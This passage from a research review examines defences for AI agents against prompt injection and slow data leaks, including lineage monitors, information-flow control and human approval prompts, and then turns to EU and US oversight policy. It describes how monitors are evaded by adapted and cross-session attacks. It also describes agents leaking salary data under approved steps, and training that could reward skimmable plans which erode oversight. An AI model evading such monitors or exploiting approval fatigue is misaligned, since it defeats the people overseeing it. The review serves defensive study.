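Hossain and colleagues then used the Llama agent to test the monitor with parts removed one at a time. They also tested the monitor on attacks designed to evade it and on records with gaps.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations caught | False alerts | Forbidden effects carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| No lineage links | 60.0% | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
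| No memory of earlier steps | 20.0% | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| No comparison with the user's limits | 37.5% | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
| Complete, against adapted attacks | 75.0% | 5 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Complete, with partial records | 63.8% | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

The monitor depends most on its memory of earlier steps. Without it, the monitor is much like a person reading a conventional prompt and misses four out of five cumulative violations. A monitor with memory but no links between files and their sources still catches 60%, presumably because a later transfer is often suspicious once an agent has read something sensitive. Catching the rest requires linking files to their sources.

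Removing the user's limits makes the monitor miss more violations and raise three times as many false alerts. A general warning that an action is "sensitive" is therefore a poor substitute for the restriction the user set.

Partial records cut detection sharply, but the agent carried out only two more forbidden effects, because the monitor blocks actions it can't assess. This blocking also reduced completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. An organisation whose tools don't report everything they do would probably see an agent that keeps getting stuck, and might be tempted to allow actions the monitor can't assess.

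The adapted attacks raised the number of forbidden effects from six to 12. The researchers fixed these attacks in advance, so a real attacker who could watch the monitor respond and try again might do better.

Speed is not an obstacle. The complete monitor added a median of 24 milliseconds per check and didn't call a language model.

### Enforcing limits by construction

Information-flow control tries to prevent a hostile note from steering the agent's important actions, whereas the lineage monitor lets the note steer the agent and tries to catch the result. Information-flow control labels data, carries the labels over to anything made from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

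Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft design called FIDES that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. In general, if z comes from x and y, its label is

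ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that still respects both.

Whether a call may run then depends on two rules. An important action may run only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. A designer can require both rules or accept either one.

An ordinary agent would lose most of its abilities under the first rule once it opened an email from outside. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar. The planning model receives only the names of variables that hold the emails. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and answers yes or no. The planning model sees only that answer. If it is yes, the planning model has the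 second model extract the details, then passes them to the calendar without reading them. A hidden instruction in an email can produce a false "yes" or a wrong date, but it can't make the agent forward the mailbox.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), commits to a plan earlier than FIDES does. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. At every tool call, a policy allows or denies the action based on those tags. FIDES plans one action at a time, so it can adapt more easily to what it finds.

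### What the designs guarantee

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on, after the researchers excluded cases they judged the benchmark had miscounted. With the rules off, 21 attacks still succeeded, so hiding the text is not enough by itself.

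The guarantee holds only if the labels are right and the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. It covers direct flows of data, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent emails a lawyer only when a confidential file mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees that the email went out learns something about the file. Preventing this would mean banning most visible actions after the agent reads anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, whose features make strong guarantees about information flow hard to prove.

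More importantly for chains of small steps, these designs defend against outsiders but not against the agent's own mistakes. In the invoice task, FIDES would keep the vendor's note from redirecting the planning model by keeping it out of that model's view. But even without an attack, an agent might misread "totals only" and attach the raw rows. A system that lets data out whenever the decision was trusted would allow this. A system that always checks the permitted readers would stop it, but would also stop the totals unless someone relaxed their label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists principled ways to relax labels and lower overhead among the field's open needs.

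### What they cost in completed tasks

With the model GPT-4o, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, even when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo tasks completed | Unprotected agent | Same agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

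Average completion across the four areas falls from 84% to 50%. Part of the loss comes from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better, raising completion of travel tasks, for example, from 41% to 68%.

A better model can't recover all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. The rules block the payment as intended, because an attacker could have written the file and a legitimate task looks exactly like an attack.

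Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still, because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out every branch in advance. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer the agent down a harmful branch already in the plan, for instance by using a fake cookie notice to make it click through to a hostile site. Labels help little because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

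### When they still need a person

When an action breaks a rule, the agent can ask for approval instead of being blocked. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this makes comparisons like the one above unfair. In these comparisons, the protected agent must finish without help, even though the unprotected agent would constantly stop for approval in many real products.

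The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, therefore counted approvals. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model knows the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
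| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The approval counts are totals across all the tasks each agent completed. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so even the first agent asked for approval less than once per task on average. The results show a large relative reduction in approvals on short tasks, but they don't show how many prompts would remain in a coding session that would otherwise have sixty.

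On a second benchmark, where an agent posted comments or upvoted posts on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. These tasks suit the design unusually well because the agent never has to read the untrusted posts to decide what to do.

Prudentia also changes what the person approves. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring an important action, the agent can ask the person to endorse the email as trustworthy and then do all ten without asking again. This should reduce fatigue, but if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the person misses it, the endorsement covers that item too. With separate approvals, the person would at least have been asked about the planted action.

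No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would review and stop any important action that came from an attack. That is hard to accept, given that Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The labels guarantee that the prompt appears, which fixes the weakness Microsoft's red team found in agents that decide for themselves when to ask, but a person may still approve the action without reading the prompt. Kolluri and colleagues suggest using the labels to show people where data came from, but leave the design of that prompt to future work.

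### Scoring a session and scoring a single step

Other monitors keep less detailed records than a full lineage graph. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the ledger, tested one monitor with and without memory of the session. The memory records what the agent has been exposed to, the permissions it has accumulated, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total spending.

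The monitor caught none of 95 critical steps in harmful sessions without memory, and all 95 with it. With memory, it also raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions. The difference shows that the missing history caused the failures. The perfect score is less informative, because the researchers wrote the sessions themselves and the kinds of attack closely match what the memory stores. With only 25 legitimate sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

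*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) used records of a real model working in a simulated environment. The paper's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It then estimates the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
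| Model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Model that also sees the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Running record of risk | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The type of task, rather than following the whole sequence, could explain nearly all of this apparently strong result. Of the 200 runs that involved handling data or communicating with others, 180 ended in a violation, compared with six of the other 157. Flagging every run of those two types, without looking at any actions, would have caught 96.8% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.7% of safe runs. The monitor also takes the type of task into account, so its score doesn't show that tracking the actions helped.

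The definition of a violation is also doubtful. Most labels came from rules based on which tools and files the agent used, which didn't account for what an email contained. An agent that read sensitive records and then emailed a summary with the sensitive details properly removed could be counted as having leaked them.

The middle row shows that giving the model three earlier actions raised detection only slightly and produced more false alarms. In a long chain, the step that matters may have happened much earlier than those three.

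Having a judge reread the whole session before each action takes a lot of computation, since *AgentTrust* (2026) puts a typical Claude Code session at over 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. *AgentTrust* reduces the computation by having its judge examine only what has changed. It also has a detector that needs less computation than the judge and looks for seven known sequences of actions, including credential theft and data leaks. The detector can raise an alarm when a sequence is only partly complete. It is useful against familiar attacks but would probably miss the invoice file, because sending a report to an approved auditor resembles none of the seven sequences unless the detector also checks what is in the report.

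### Chains that outlast a session

A monitor that starts afresh with each task can't detect a chain that began in an earlier one. In an example from Azarafrooz (2026), *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, an agent summarises a secret setting in a weekly digest. In a later session, an agent attaches the digest to a status update and sends it outside the company. If the record of the digest's origin was lost when the first session ended, even a perfect lineage monitor in the second would not flag the leak.

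The same gap appears when one agent saves a file to a shared folder and another picks it up. To close it, every tool and system that handles the file has to preserve its lineage and pass it on, which is a much larger engineering job than recording one agent's calls. The results with partial records suggest what happens when the lineage is incomplete.

Azarafrooz tested whether a model could find such chains by reading the messages instead. One version judged each session separately, and another read a log of all sessions. Both versions' detection rates fell by about half when the attacks were rewritten so that only the combination of sessions revealed them, rather than buried among ordinary messages. The full log fitted easily within the model's reading limit, so missing text wasn't the cause. Only the version that kept just the 50 most suspicious fragments held up on both sets of attacks.

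This early result comes from 54 scenarios in each set and one family of models, and Azarafrooz presents it as evidence of the general pattern, not of exact rates. It suggests that giving a monitor more history won't solve the problem alone. A monitor that reads everything can also be attacked, because messages that are harmless in separate sessions may form a prompt injection when the log combines them.

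Some chains leave no lineage for a monitor to trace. For example, an attacker can ask hundreds of harmless questions and assemble the answers into a map of a company's systems. No file passes between the steps, and the map exists only in the attacker's notes. If the questions come from several accounts, the monitor also has to link them to one person.

### Vague limits and false alarms

Like Anthropic's automated reviewer, a lineage monitor depends on limits that somebody has stated. A recorder can prove that `report.csv` came from the raw rows, but it can't determine whether the user objects to that. If the user never says "totals only", detection could fall about as much as it did when Hossain and colleagues removed the user's limits.

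False alarms matter more as violations become rarer. Suppose 20 of 10,000 consequential actions are forbidden, and the ledger's monitor performs as it did in the detection test. It would stop about 19 of the 20, along with about 582 harmless ones. The number of harmless actions stopped may be too high, because the researchers matched the harmless test cases to the attacks, and ordinary actions may be easier to clear.

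If the software asked a person about these actions instead of blocking them, the person would see about 600 prompts instead of 10,000. One prompt in 32 would be for a forbidden action, up from one in 500. That is a much better use of attention, but the other 31 would still be false alarms, and people would have good reason to start approving prompts without reading them.

The outcome would then depend heavily on what the prompt shows them. If they refused forbidden actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about three of the 19 that the monitor had found. If the prompt showed the ledger and they approved actions at the rates found in the interface study, they would stop about 14 and wrongly refuse about 83 harmless actions, compared with 582 under automatic blocking. Those rates are optimistic because the study used an even mix of forbidden and harmless requests. These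 numbers favor blocking when a mistake is irreversible, and asking for approval when stopped work does more harm than an occasional breach.

Monitors can also refer too many plans to people. In a stress test of 200 plans, the monitor in *NEXUS* sent 121 to a person, although the researchers thought only 54 needed human review. Of the 71 plans it should have blocked outright, it sent 35 to a person instead.

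Hossain and colleagues propose narrowing people's role by having the monitor block clear violations and refer only unknown cases to them, stating what evidence is missing. A person can resolve such a case if they know the missing fact, for instance because they made the file themselves. Otherwise, they are asked to approve a file whose origin neither they nor the monitor can establish.

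## What law and policy expect a human approval to prove

If someone approves a file whose origin nobody can establish, the log records "approved", just as it would if they had checked every row. The record shows that a person had the chance to refuse and didn't, but not that they understood what they were approving.

Such a log can reassure an organisation more than it should. A director who sees 10,000 approvals and no incidents may conclude that people checked 10,000 actions, and give the agent more access. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it. An organisation that knew it had no working check would probably be more careful about what the agent could access.

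### Five approvals and a leaked salary list

In a submission to the US government, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that has no access to a company's HR system but works out what employees earn from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Suppose, to fill in the details, that a manager had asked this agent for a staffing plan and approved five steps:

1. Open the department's budget.
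2. Read a folder of offer letters on the shared drive.
3. Search the web for typical pay.
4. Save `staffing-plan.xlsx`.
5. Send the file to the team.

The file contains an estimate of every colleague's salary. The log contains five approvals, all in the manager's name.

The manager is partly responsible. They could have opened the file before sending it, and the request to read offer letters should have made them pause. But the last prompt showed only an ordinary file name and familiar recipients. The employer had blocked one system but left much the same information in a folder the agent could read, and it also decided how much work the manager had to supervise. The developer designed a prompt that left out the file's contents and sources, even though its software had handled every step.

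A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask what the manager, the employer and the developer could each have known and changed at the time. By that test, most of it falls on the employer and the developer. If the prompt had read "contains estimated salaries of 14 named employees, based on their offer letters", and the manager had approved it in two seconds, much more would fall on the manager. An ordinary log would look the same in both cases and would name only the manager. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need to know what was on the screen, what limits were in force, what the agent had done earlier and how long the manager took to answer. A court would also have to consider contracts, employment law and data-protection law.

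The company might not treat the leak as a security incident. Anthropic points out that the usual US government definition covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". This agent was allowed to read every document it used, and the five approvals make its authority look stronger. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Microsoft also told the government that incident definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

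Anthropic describes these as failures in which "nothing malfunctioned", a description that serves its interests because it sells agents. Most employees without access to the HR system would understand that colleagues' salaries were off limits, so an employer could reasonably call it a fault when an agent doesn't treat them that way.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a legal standard for human oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The provider, which develops the system, must build in suitable oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

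European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the official text, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
- Remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions.
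- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop the system safely.

The list doesn't require a person to approve each action, and a log of approvals doesn't prove that the person could do any of these things. The manager in the salary example could have had a stop button without knowing there was a reason to use it.

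Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only if the result is a remote identification of a person from biometric data, such as their face. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify the identification separately. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

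The AI Act requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't say that anyone must show that overseers resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this requirement and the uneven way the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. Awareness alone may achieve little, since few people in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed the attack even after a warning at the start.

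Article 14 doesn't mention fatigue from repeated prompts either. A regulator could still argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a system that sends them more requests than they can read.

### When it applies, and to which agents

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act in July 2026. Its preamble says that technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates for the high-risk rules:

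- 2 December 2027 for systems with a use listed in Annex III of the Act. SAIG, in a guide to the Act's deadlines, gives education, employment, law enforcement and border control as examples.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

Ordinary coding and office agents usually fall outside Article 14, because they aren't used for purposes listed in Annex III and aren't part of a regulated product. The Omnibus also clarifies that a system intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience isn't a safety component, even if it is built into a regulated product.

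The legal duties that apply to an agent depend on its intended purpose, so they can differ between two agents that run on the same model. An agent that fixes a login test is outside the high-risk rules, while one sold to rank job applicants would probably be covered by them. Even in an Annex III area, a provider may determine that its system isn't high-risk because it does only narrow or administrative tasks. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, says such providers face lighter registration requirements.

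The Omnibus also affects who would investigate a failed approval. When one company makes both the model and the high-risk agent, the EU's AI Office supervises that company, with some exceptions, but not a separate employer that uses the agent. In a high-risk version of the salary case, one authority could be responsible for the design of the prompt and another for the working conditions of the person who answered it. The AI Office can order companies to keep the data it needs to assess compliance, which could include approval logs.

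### What companies told the US government

The US standards agency NIST took comments on agent security from January to March 9, 2026. NIST (2026) says the responses will inform voluntary guidelines, so the guidelines will not bind companies the way Article 14 eventually will.

In its submission, Anthropic identifies consent fatigue as a risk when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. It still calls approval of each action "an important backstop", but wants oversight to shift towards reviewing plans, having the model ask when it is unsure, and flagging actions that are irreversible or have a large effect, such as deleting a production database or sending a message to a large distribution list.

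Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as on the simplest. The company argues that these questions can work better than blanket approval prompts because they depend on the model's assessment of the situation rather than on a fixed rule.

Microsoft's red team recommended close to the opposite three months later, after getting past agents that decided themselves when to ask. The two positions are compatible if the model asks questions in addition to those required by fixed triggers. Asking helps when the agent doesn't know what the user wants, but an agent following an attacker's instructions may not be unsure. Anthropic concedes in its submission that a model often can't tell whether an action is consequential, because it can't see the context it is working in.

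Anthropic is also more confident in its submission than in its study of experienced users who turn off prompts. In the submission, it says that oversight "has not decreased, it has moved", but the evidence supports only the study's more cautious wording.

Many others asked that people review only the riskier actions. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists human oversight that varies with risk among the most common requests. Like the red team's advice, this works poorly when every step looks minor. In the salary example, opening a budget and searching the web would both rate as low-risk. Sending a spreadsheet to colleagues might too, unless the software accounted for where the spreadsheet's data came from.

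*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting for agents. CRA (2026), which represents computing researchers, asked NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into "specific, testable practices" for coding agents, with accountable roles such as code owner and security reviewer. NIST can't force anyone to adopt such practices, but a customer or auditor could use them to ask who held each role and what they had checked.

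The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al.), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats human approval as one of several safeguards. Its companion report on agents includes human oversight among ten principles, alongside limits on access, auditable records, and the ability to interrupt the agent. The report spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, because none of them can make an agent safe alone.

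The companion report draws partly on input from leading developers and cites the AI company Perplexity's submission to the US consultation. Its agreement with the industry is therefore not independent support for the industry's view.

### The feedback loop

All these proposals assume that a person will be ready when the important request arrives. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operators have when they have to intervene.

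The paper adds a way in which training could make this worse:

1. The agent does more of the work, and the person's attention and skill decline.
2. The person approves more quickly, especially when the agent's explanation reads well.
3. The developer treats these approvals as evidence of success.
4. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
5. People scrutinise those plans even less.

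This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval as a stand-in for correct, well-checked action. The paper rightly calls the loop "potential". It cites research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, which supports part of the argument, but it doesn't follow any agent through the whole loop. The third step is the least certain, because the paper doesn't show that developers train agents on answers to approval prompts. If they don't, fatigue still weakens oversight, but the agent doesn't learn to exploit it by this route.

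One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan.

Its remedies have had uneven testing:

| Remedy | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's, or states what assumption the approval rests on | Some evidence from other AI tools that it reduces over-reliance, though users may dislike it |
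| Monitoring of approval quality | Software tracks whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise | This measure is a new proposal; planted errors can measure attention, but that doesn't show that monitoring improves it |
| Separate reviewer | Someone who gains nothing from the agent's output decides on it | No test with agent approvals seems to exist |

Li and colleagues' interrupting alert comes closest to a test of friction with agents. It helped, but most people still missed the attack. The paper calls for researchers to evaluate such measures.

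The paper acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people are judged by it. For example, a reviewer whose employer checks how long each decision takes can leave the prompt open while doing something else.

Most people who approve their own agent's work want it finished, as the manager in the salary example wanted the staffing plan finished. A reviewer who doesn't benefit from the work wouldn't have that incentive, but also wouldn't know what the user meant, and that knowledge is the best reason to ask a person at all. Separate review is therefore better suited to rules that don't depend on the user's wishes, such as who may see salary data, than to questions about what the user wanted.

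### Should a model take over routine approvals?

The best case for automated review is that people already give routine prompts little attention. In Anthropic's test, a model caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did and wasn't subject to fatigue. Anthropic's submission adds that someone who has to approve every action "might as well do the task directly". People would probably lose little useful practice by handing over these prompts, because clicking "yes" 97 times out of 100 is poor training for spotting the exceptions.

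The strongest argument against using an automated reviewer starts with its effect on the human approver, who would receive only the rare and difficult cases after following little of the work that led to them. The approver's skill might decline unnoticed for months while the reviewer handled everything, until a case came up that required it. Someone also has to check the reviewer. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to verify the resulting oversight. If a company tuned its reviewer to match past human approvals, the reviewer would also learn from the careless ones.

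The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since the position paper also calls for saving human attention for decisions that need judgement, having software check what it can, and grouping related actions for review. It argues against leaving a person in charge without keeping them capable of the job, and recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. An automated reviewer could free up time for that practice, but only if the employer doesn't fill the time with more agents to supervise.

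A long experiment could test much of this disagreement, but nobody seems to have published one. One group of staff would answer routine prompts for several months, while another would see only the cases that an automated reviewer referred to them. Researchers would then give both groups the same difficult cases, including chains in which no single step looks wrong, and compare how many each group caught.
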